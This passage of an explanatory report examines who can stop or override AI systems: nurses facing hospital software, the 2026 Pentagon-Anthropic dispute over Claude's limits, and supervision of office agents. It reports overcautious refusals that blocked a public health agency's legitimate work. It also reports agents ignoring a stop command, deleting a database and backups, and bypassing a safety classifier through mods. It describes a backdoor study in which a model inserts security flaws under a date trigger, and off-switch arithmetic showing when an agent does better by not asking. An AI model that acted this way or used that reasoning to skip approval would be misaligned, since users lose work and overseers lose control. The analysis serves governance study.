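Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a national rule in the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025). It would ban retaliation and let clinicians sue, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*. It would also restrict the sharing of override data that identify individual clinicians. Hospitals need to know how often people reject the software's advice because frequent overrides may reveal a fault in the software, but a manager could use the same records to find and punish the nurses who disagree most. The bill went to committee in October 2025 and will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

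By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *HB4804* (2026) would put AI decision support under a registered nurse's control and let regulators discipline nurses who break the bill's rules. The nurse would be responsible, but the official summary mentions no protection from an employer who pressures her to follow the software.

Unions have won some protections without waiting for legislation. Peltz (2026) reported a tentative deal in February for more than 4,000 striking nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Their union, NYSNA, says a later contract at the group's Brooklyn Methodist hospital protects nurses' clinical judgment from AI. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh also won limits on AI, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

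Other agreements give workers influence before a system reaches patients. National Nurses United says a contract for 25,000 University of California nurses guarantees them a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology. Kaiser's agreement with a group of unions, as published by one of them, UNAC/UHCP (2026), promises to complement clinical judgment with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" leaves a lot of room for disagreement about when a nurse may intervene.

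Contracts like these cover only the workers in the bargaining unit, and some of their promises are modest. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to NYSNA's leaders, reports that one of the union's new contracts lets nurses use their own judgment when they disagree with AI. But if AI directly reduces staffing, the contract only requires management to discuss in good faith how to avoid this. The remaining nurses would still have the right to override the software, but they would have less time to examine each patient and decide whether to do so.

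## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets limits on a general-purpose model

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work. Anthropic wanted a say over how a customer used its product, much as nurses who want to override hospital software want a say over a system their employer bought. Claude is a general-purpose model, so the same product can summarise a patient's file, write software or help plan an air strike. A customer who buys it for one of these tasks can use it for the others unless somebody sets limits.

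### Two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. That July it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

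Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The second ban applied only to fully autonomous weapons, not to all lethal work. Claude was part of the Maven targeting system, for example.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

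The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The disagreement was mainly about who could rule those uses out.

### The deadline and the blacklist

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

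Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." But the talks failed, and the same week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

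### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Under his January order, new AI contracts should include the "any lawful use" clause. But the public knows little about the exact terms. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, sued for more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Of the contracts it had received by September, only one, with OpenAI, covered work on classified networks. The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model designed to rarely refuse requests.

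OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

A supplier's control over individual operations depends largely on who runs such a layer. If the supplier runs the filter and can block a request as a soldier makes it, the supplier may have more control than Anthropic had through its two bans, even under a contract that permits all lawful uses. If the department runs the filter and can switch it off, the supplier has very little control.

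### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech by punishing it for criticising them publicly, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's final order still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier.

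The other case, in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, concerned a designation under a 2018 procurement law. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California injunction concerned a different law and stayed in force, although the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the appeals court's decision as undoing it.

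On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that officials had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

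The courts also differed over which model mattered. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't alter a model already on the Pentagon's systems, and noted that the department decides whether to install a new one. Katsas said at the hearing that everyone knew the department would need a new model within three months, and that it would be totally different.

The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. Officials who expected it would probably not have kept negotiating a contract. They more plausibly worried about depending on a supplier whose limits might get in their way, but they could have dealt with that by buying from someone else.

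On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the California judgment blocks the wider bans.

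A win for Anthropic might change little in practice. In September, Michael said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models and would finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The department's case

The department's first argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, and Congress can question the defense secretary and cut his budget, but neither voters nor Congress can remove Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that WFMD reproduces, "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief". A company with different politics could likewise forbid the use of its model in a war that Congress had authorised.

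The second argument is that the law already sets limits. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, the Constitution restricts searches, and Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons. On this view, Anthropic wanted to add its own rules to the public ones. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

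This argument is weaker than it sounds, because somebody has to decide which uses are lawful. For secret operations, the government's own lawyers usually decide, and courts may never review their advice. In practice, "all lawful uses" can therefore mean whatever uses those lawyers approve.

The most urgent argument is that a supplier might interfere during an operation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. He also says an Anthropic executive questioned, to another contractor, the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

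If Michael's account of the meeting is right, he had good reason to reject the arrangement. A similar rule sidelined Patriot crews in 2003, even though they only had to ask another part of the same military.

### The company's case

Anthropic's main argument about weapons concerned reliability. According to the Congressional Research Service, Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Models like Claude can misjudge a situation or depart from their instructions, and these errors are more dangerous when nobody is supervising. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it had good evidence of how the model fails.

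But the Pentagon knows things the company doesn't, including the mission, the enemy and the alternatives, and it tests each new Claude model before using it. A model that makes more mistakes than a trained soldier might still be better than an older missile. Reliability also changes, so this argument is stronger for a ban that the two sides revisit with each new model than for a permanent one.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". If an agency lawfully bought location records for ten million phones, its human analysts alone might study a few hundred people. But with a model that can read all the records, the agency could work out where all ten million people worship, which doctors they see and whom they meet, perhaps without breaking any law. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans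 than its user intended.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. It is harder to explain why a company should fill that gap. Americans shouldn't have to depend on a private company to defend their constitutional rights, according to a letter urging Congress to investigate, reported in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). This is a reason for Congress to legislate, but it doesn't oblige the company to assist with surveillance in the meantime.

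Anthropic's last argument concerned responsibility for its own product. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Manufacturers normally have to warn customers about dangerous uses, and may decline to sell, but they don't always control what happens after a sale. American doctors, for example, may prescribe a drug for a condition the FDA never approved it to treat, and its maker can't forbid them. Responsibility for Claude therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the model's weaknesses and a right to turn down a contract, but a weaker basis for telling a customer how to use the model after buying it.

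### One strike or a whole kind of use

Deciding on a strike is different from deciding what a model may be used for. Anthropic's bans ruled out two kinds of use in advance, and nobody at the company would have approved or stopped an individual attack. Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted a "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military fits the phone call that Michael described much better than the bans.

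The distinction is less clear in borderline cases. Suppose Claude recommends 500 targets in a day and an officer approves each after a ten-second glance. Under Directive 3000.09 an operator has selected the targets, so the weapons aren't autonomous. Anthropic might see this as lethal autonomous warfare because the officer's approval is only nominal. The dispute would then be about one operation rather than a kind of use, and someone would have to settle it, possibly during a war. Something like this seems to have happened, since the D.C. Circuit mentions a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way.

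A better contract could have avoided much of this. It could have used the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and sent disagreements, after an operation, to an arbitrator with a security clearance but no power to halt operations. The company would have kept its limits, and commanders would not have had to wait for its permission.

The "all lawful uses" clause has a different weakness. It lets commanders use the model for any lawful task but doesn't identify the tasks the model does badly. A commander could comply with the clause and still rely on Claude for something Anthropic knows it can't do.

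### What a supplier can enforce

Anthropic's actual power depended on where Claude ran. On its own servers, a supplier can watch how customers use a model, block requests and close accounts. It loses most of these powers when the model runs on a classified network. If the customer also holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and can retrain it, the customer can remove nearly all of the supplier's remaining power.

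| Means of control | Claude on the Pentagon's national security systems | A customer who holds the weights and can retrain the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Still binding, but Anthropic can't see violations | Still binding, and equally hard to check |
| Trained refusals | Still work, because they are part of the model | Work until the customer trains them away |
| Filters that block requests | None that Anthropic runs; Claude Gov's monitor can't intervene | The customer can remove them |
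| Monitoring | The monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores | None, unless the customer shares its records |
| Withdrawal of service | Anthropic can withhold new models but can't shut down an installed one | The same |

Anthropic had no technical way to hold military customers to the two bans. It could learn of a violation only from the department, a contractor or the press. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic's enquiries about military use alarmed officials. Asking questions was one of the few ways the company could check that the department was keeping to the contract, but the department took the questions as a sign that Anthropic would interfere. Regular reports to a few Anthropic employees with security clearances might have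 alarmed officials less.

Trained refusals are the only means in the table that can affect a single task on a classified system. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but the model couldn't tell that its user was entitled to an answer. A similar refusal could leave an intelligence analyst without help at a critical moment, even though nobody at Anthropic had decided to intervene.

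Katsas asked why Anthropic couldn't build its ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. The company's lawyer replied that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reports. The difficulty is that a request may not show how the answer will be used. If software asks Claude whether an image shows a tank, the answer could go to an analyst or straight to a missile. If Claude refused all such requests to keep its answers from reaching missiles, it would also refuse the ones made for analysts.

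In his memo, Michael raised the more alarming possibility that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government has since stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a supplier could hide something in a future model before delivery. This is technically possible. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic staff trained a model to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and tests that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

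But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Unless the department has a particular reason to distrust Anthropic, excluding the company does little to reduce the danger, and testing every supplier's models more thoroughly would reduce it more.

### A controller the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to commanders, operators, testers, lawyers and senior officials. It has no separate role for the developer of a general-purpose model. That developer may never have designed a weapon, but it has already influenced what the model will refuse and where it is likely to fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so the omission has mattered little so far.

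A developer in Anthropic's position can't stop an installed model, so it is a poor choice for emergency control. But it may know about weaknesses that no commander would discover in time. A sensible rule would require the developer to disclose these weaknesses before the department approves a weapon, and to disclose new ones whenever it learns of them. The developer would then be responsible for what it knew and concealed, while commanders would be responsible for how they used the model. Neither Anthropic's bans nor the "all lawful uses" clause divides responsibility this clearly.

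Congress could also decide which uses to forbid. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law, demand more notice of how the department uses AI, or refuse to fund particular uses. A funding ban on mass surveillance with AI would achieve much of what Anthropic wanted and apply to every supplier, and voters could remove the legislators who passed it.

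Without such a law, a supplier's limits depend largely on its bargaining power. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on a number of classified systems. This gave Anthropic some leverage. Michael has since called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake. Using several models protects the military if one company withdraws or falls behind, but it also lets officials choose whichever supplier objects least. By September, soldiers using Maven had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead of Claude.

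## Office and personal agents: interrupting and approving software that acts

A general-purpose AI agent can use software tools to act, for example by sending messages, running code or buying things. Most people who give an agent access to their email accept the developer's terms and choose from the settings on offer, whereas the Pentagon could argue with Anthropic for months about the limits on Claude. Users can usually stop an agent with a click, but this doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email that a customer has read.

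### From a goal to an action

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Each dot runs on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web and use any of over 4,000 apps that its user connects, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Like most current agents, it works in roughly this way:

1. The user gives it a goal, such as organising a conference.
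2. The model breaks the goal into steps, and revises this plan as results come in.
3. For each step, the model writes a request that names a tool and what to do with it, such as the email program and the text of a message. This is a tool call.
4. The software around the model, often called the harness, checks whether the agent has permission to use that tool and whether a person must approve the action first.
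5. If the call is allowed, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step.

Memory lets an agent use the user's preferences and earlier work in later tasks. On a large job, an agent may pass some of the work to sub-agents, which are additional copies of a model with their own instructions and tools.

A dot also works without being asked. When its user is busy elsewhere, it reads the connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Separating reading from acting is sensible, because reading leaves nothing to undo. But reading can still lead to harm if a later message from the agent reveals something private it read.

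### Approving, pausing and undoing

Users of OpenAI's dots choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). They can also set custom rules, and OpenAI adds a separate check before a dot acts (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). A new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect background tasks (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). In offices, some of this control belongs to the employer. Administrators of ChatGPT Work, a related OpenAI product, decide which tools it can connect to and what it can do with them (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*).

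Purchases have the strictest controls. Before a dot buys anything, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agent never receives the card details, and buyers keep their card's usual protections in eligible disputes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Those protections still help after a bad approval, such as when a buyer sees the right item at the expected price but doesn't notice that the agent chose a seller who gives no refunds. The approval requirements may be loosened later, since Steele reports that OpenAI wants agents to have more control eventually.

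Each way of intervening stops something different:

| What the person does | What it prevents | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an approval | That action | Earlier steps and the agent's other tasks |
| Pauses or stops a task | Further steps in that task | Sent messages, purchases, scheduled tasks and work given to other agents |
| Revokes access to an account | Further use of that account | Information the agent has already copied |
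| Undoes an action | Some or all of its lasting effects | Anything people did in response, such as booking travel |

Suppose an agent organising a conference emails 60 speakers the wrong date, pays a venue's deposit and asks a sub-agent to reserve hotel rooms. The user sees the mistake five minutes later and presses stop. The speakers still have the wrong date, the venue still has the deposit, and the sub-agent may keep reserving rooms if the stop command reaches only the main agent. Stopping can make things worse if it prevents the agent from sending a correction. An agent needs a planned safe state, just as a robot does if it would drop its load when the power goes off. A good stop function would block new actions, pass the command to every sub-agent and list whatever is still in effect.

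The stop command also has to reach a component that will carry it out. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, told her agent to stop deleting her emails in bulk, but it continued. An instruction in the chat is only text for the model to interpret, and long conversations can push earlier instructions out of the text it works from. Lambert therefore puts the controls in the harness, which can block a tool call whatever the model writes.

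Even a stop button that works perfectly can be too slow. In another case Lambert mentions, a company founder said a coding agent had deleted his firm's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Only a limit set beforehand, such as denying the agent permission to delete backups, would have helped.

The user or employer will often have to answer for the mistakes that remain. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

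### What users do with these powers

The best public data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company studied sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. Most of the data are from late 2025 and early 2026.

At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with about 5 percent for new users.

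Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being in the loop) to watching and intervening when necessary (being on the loop). That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with users paying less attention. A turn that runs without approvals may last longer and include more actions, which leaves more to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as the company acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions are probably those who liked the agent from the start. None of the figures show whether users interrupted in time to prevent a mistake.

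Claude also stops by itself to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35 percent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11 percent of stops were to request approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude's questions are useful because an agent may detect its own uncertainty before its user can see anything wrong, but they can't catch a mistake that the agent makes confidently.

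In the wider sample, people were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent of those on complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Claude produced these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the real level of supervision is probably lower. The sample covers one company's models, and nearly half of it was software engineering, where programmers can test code before releasing it in a way that nobody can test an apology to a client.

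Newer figures are less favourable to human approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, replacing most of the user's approvals with a classifier, a separate program that screens commands. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes the company's reasons. Users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, and in a controlled study human reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent.

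The 97 percent figure proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The 13.6 percent figure is much more worrying, because it means those reviewers would let through 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, while the classifier would let through 110. Anthropic has an interest in a product that interrupts its customers less, and people would soon switch off a classifier that also blocked many harmless commands. Still, it is hard to dismiss a gap that large, and it fits what experiments have found about doctors and radiologists.

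Pipeline Mag reports that since October, add-ons called mods have been able to approve a tool call before the classifier checks it. A user who installs a mod may be giving its author, a stranger, the power to approve tool calls. The article bases this warning on how mods work and doesn't report any incidents.

A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 mainly examines whether people without programming experience can direct the agent. This also matters for supervision, because someone who can't read code has little basis for rejecting a command.

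### A hundred minutes an hour

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one:

200 actions × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes of attention per hour

One person can't keep up with even one such agent. If she did nothing else, she could review 120 of its 200 actions an hour. She would have to cut each review to 18 seconds, slow the agent down, or approve some actions without reading them. An army reviewing target lists in Gaza could assign more reviewers, but someone who uses an agent to save time will not hire two people to watch it.

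Reviewing only the irreversible actions looks far more practical. If they made up 0.8 percent of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, there would be one or two an hour, and she could spend five minutes on each. An agent that mostly writes to customers would have many more, because nobody can take back a letter after sending it. The harness also has to detect which actions are irreversible, and the call that deleted the founder's backups may have looked like any other. Small reversible changes can also add up. If an agent makes 50 slightly wrong edits to a price list, someone can reverse them all, but customers may already have ordered at those prices.

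Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The arithmetic supports that conclusion, which also suits the company. But approval may still be useful for the few actions that matter most.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

Stopping an agent can change how it behaves later. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If people often interrupt it in one situation, it may learn to avoid that situation or to avoid being interrupted.

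Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They imagine a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which earns it more reward. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down outdoors and bring it inside to keep it dry. The robot loses its reward on those days, so it may learn to stay indoors even in dry weather, which the person didn't intend.

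Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's own choice with another behaviour, such as stopping. Roughly speaking, a learner is safely interruptible if it still ends up learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether it does depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods use these formulas:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action

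Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the *actual* next action

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. For simplicity, this example sets it to 1. Going outside earns the robot 10 if it can carry on and 0 if someone shuts it down, which happens half the time. Sorting boxes indoors earns 7. Q-learning calculates values as if the best action will follow, so it gives going outside a value of 10 and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa averages what actually happens, so it gives going outside a value of 5 and the robot stays indoors.

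Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under the usual conditions for it to learn, which include a finite number of situations and repeated attempts at every action. The chance that an interruption succeeds can approach certainty, provided it rises slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a modified version is. They also proved that an idealised learner with unlimited computing power is safely interruptible in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate, provided the learner explores enough.

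These proofs describe what happens after unlimited learning and don't guarantee that a stop button works. A safely interruptible agent has not learned to resist the button, but it also has no particular reason to protect the button. The theorems also don't cover most of today's language-model agents. Companies generally train these with methods that learn from the actions the model took, which is closer to Sarsa. A language model can also reason about being shut down without having experienced it, because its training text contains many discussions of it.

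### When it pays to ask

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent that wants to help a person has a reason to let that person stop it. The agent in their model can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the agent has only a range of possible values for it.

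Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over those possibilities, and switching off is worth 0. If the person judges perfectly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the agent thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

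Suppose the agent thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent should clearly ask. It gains by letting the person stop it because she knows something it doesn't.

The result changes if the agent is more confident and the person makes mistakes. Suppose it is 95 percent sure of +10, with a 5 percent chance of −20, and the person makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time whichever is true:

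- Acting: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5
- Deferring: 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.4

The agent now does better by not asking, because the person would block too many good actions. With these payoffs, it should defer to her only if it is less than about 89 percent sure, or if her error rate is below about 9.5 percent. The model doesn't include the delay of waiting for an answer, which would make asking even less attractive.

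A person who approves almost everything creates the opposite problem. Suppose the agent is again 60 percent sure, but its supervisor approves every good action and catches only 13.6 percent of bad ones, like the reviewers in Anthropic's controlled study. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.864 × (−20), or about −0.9, so doing nothing would be better than asking her.

An agent's confidence doesn't justify skipping approval. The 95 percent is the agent's own estimate, and a mistaken idea of what its user wants may make the agent both wrong and confident. If the true probability is 60 percent, acting is worth −2, while deferring to the same fallible person is worth 3.2. An agent that decides for itself when to ask is least likely to ask when it is overconfident. A fixed rule that some actions always need approval wastes a little time when the agent is right, but it doesn't depend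 on the agent knowing when it is wrong.

### How well models keep to their limits

Developers and outside testers spent much of 2026 checking whether models stay within the limits they are given. They generally found that the newest models do so in most tests, but that none does so every time, and that results vary widely even among models from the same company. Testers often design the tests to elicit rule-breaking, so the failure rates don't show how often models break rules in ordinary use. Many models also recognise that they may be in a test, which makes good results harder to trust.

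Even a very low rate of permission violations would matter at scale. If an agent exceeded its permissions once in every 10,000 actions, a person whose agent took 200 actions an hour for 40 hours a week would see a violation less than once a week. A company with 1,000 such agents would have about 800 a week. Most might be trivial, such as opening the wrong folder, but someone would have to find the few that weren't. This is a strong reason to enforce permissions in the harness as well as train the model to respect them.

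### Rules for models and for organisations

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts a very high priority on not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie to the people legitimately responsible for it, sabotage their work or resist being corrected or shut down. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it, so it doesn't want this commitment to depend on Claude's own judgment that oversight is worthwhile. This directly addresses the weakness in the off-switch game, where an agent defers only as long as it is uncertain.

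The September 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave, dealt more specifically with long tasks. OpenAI has since reorganised the guide, but in that version an agent was to work within an agreed scope that settled which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause for approval. Each scope also needed a shutdown timer or something similar, so that the agent's activity would end unless someone renewed it. The Pentagon's directive puts a similar limit on weapons. A timer suits office agents particularly well, because people forget about tasks they have delegated, and an agent can usually wait for a new instruction without endangering anyone.

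Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave. A customer can't tell from them whether a given model will comply, and neither specifies who in an office should watch it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to choose suitable tasks, restrict each agent's tools and data before it starts, and allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved. Organisations should require a person's approval at significant checkpoints, such as before actions with high stakes or permanent effects. They should also test and monitor their agents and train the employees who use them, partly so that employees keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

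The framework is voluntary, and existing law still determines who pays for a mistake. But unlike the developers' rules, the framework recommends checking whether human oversight works, given the danger of automation bias. An employer could do this cheaply by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the harness will never carry out, and counting how many reviewers reject it.

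## Which requirements still work when one agent does all three kinds of task

Most rules on human control are written for machines with one job. A missile, an insulin pump and a fraud filter each have known users and known ways of failing, so lawmakers can write rules to fit each one. A general-purpose agent may draft a staff rota and summarise drone footage on the same day. The rules for weapons, medicine and work might then all apply to it, and they differ greatly on the three questions about stopping, deciding and taking responsibility for the result.

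| | Weapons | Medicine | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the system? | An operator, if the weapon is supervised; otherwise limits on time and area must end the attack | The patient or a clinician, who may then have to take over the treatment | Anyone within reach of a dangerous machine; only the employer, if software makes a decision |
| What must a human know and decide? | Where, when and against what to use the weapon, and its likely effects | Whether the treatment suits this patient | In the EU, whether the facts justify this decision about this worker |
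| Who answers for the result? | The commander and the state, though individuals rarely face punishment | The clinician and her employer, sometimes the manufacturer | The employer or platform |
| Who is the affected person? | The person attacked | The patient | The worker |
| Can that person object? | Not beforehand; survivors and relatives can complain afterwards | Yes, by refusing treatment or suing later | Yes, usually after the decision, or beforehand if the work is dangerous |

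The last row explains much of the rest of the table. A patient can act as a safeguard by refusing a drug, and a driver can tell a reviewer about the closed bridge. A commander gets no such help from the people he attacks, so weapons rules have to put nearly all their safeguards before launch.

### A hypothetical night in a military hospital

Imagine an agent that the armed forces of an EU country use in their hospital network during a war. The nurses are civilian employees. Managers have told the agent to keep the wards staffed, renew patients' regular medicines and share information that helps to protect ambulances. One night it does three things:

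- Ambulance crews have logged 14 places where they are collecting wounded people. The agent forecasts a busy night and moves six nurses to the night shift. One of them is asleep, misses the message and doesn't come in. The agent flags her for discipline because this is her third absence of the year.
- It renews an outpatient's prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner.
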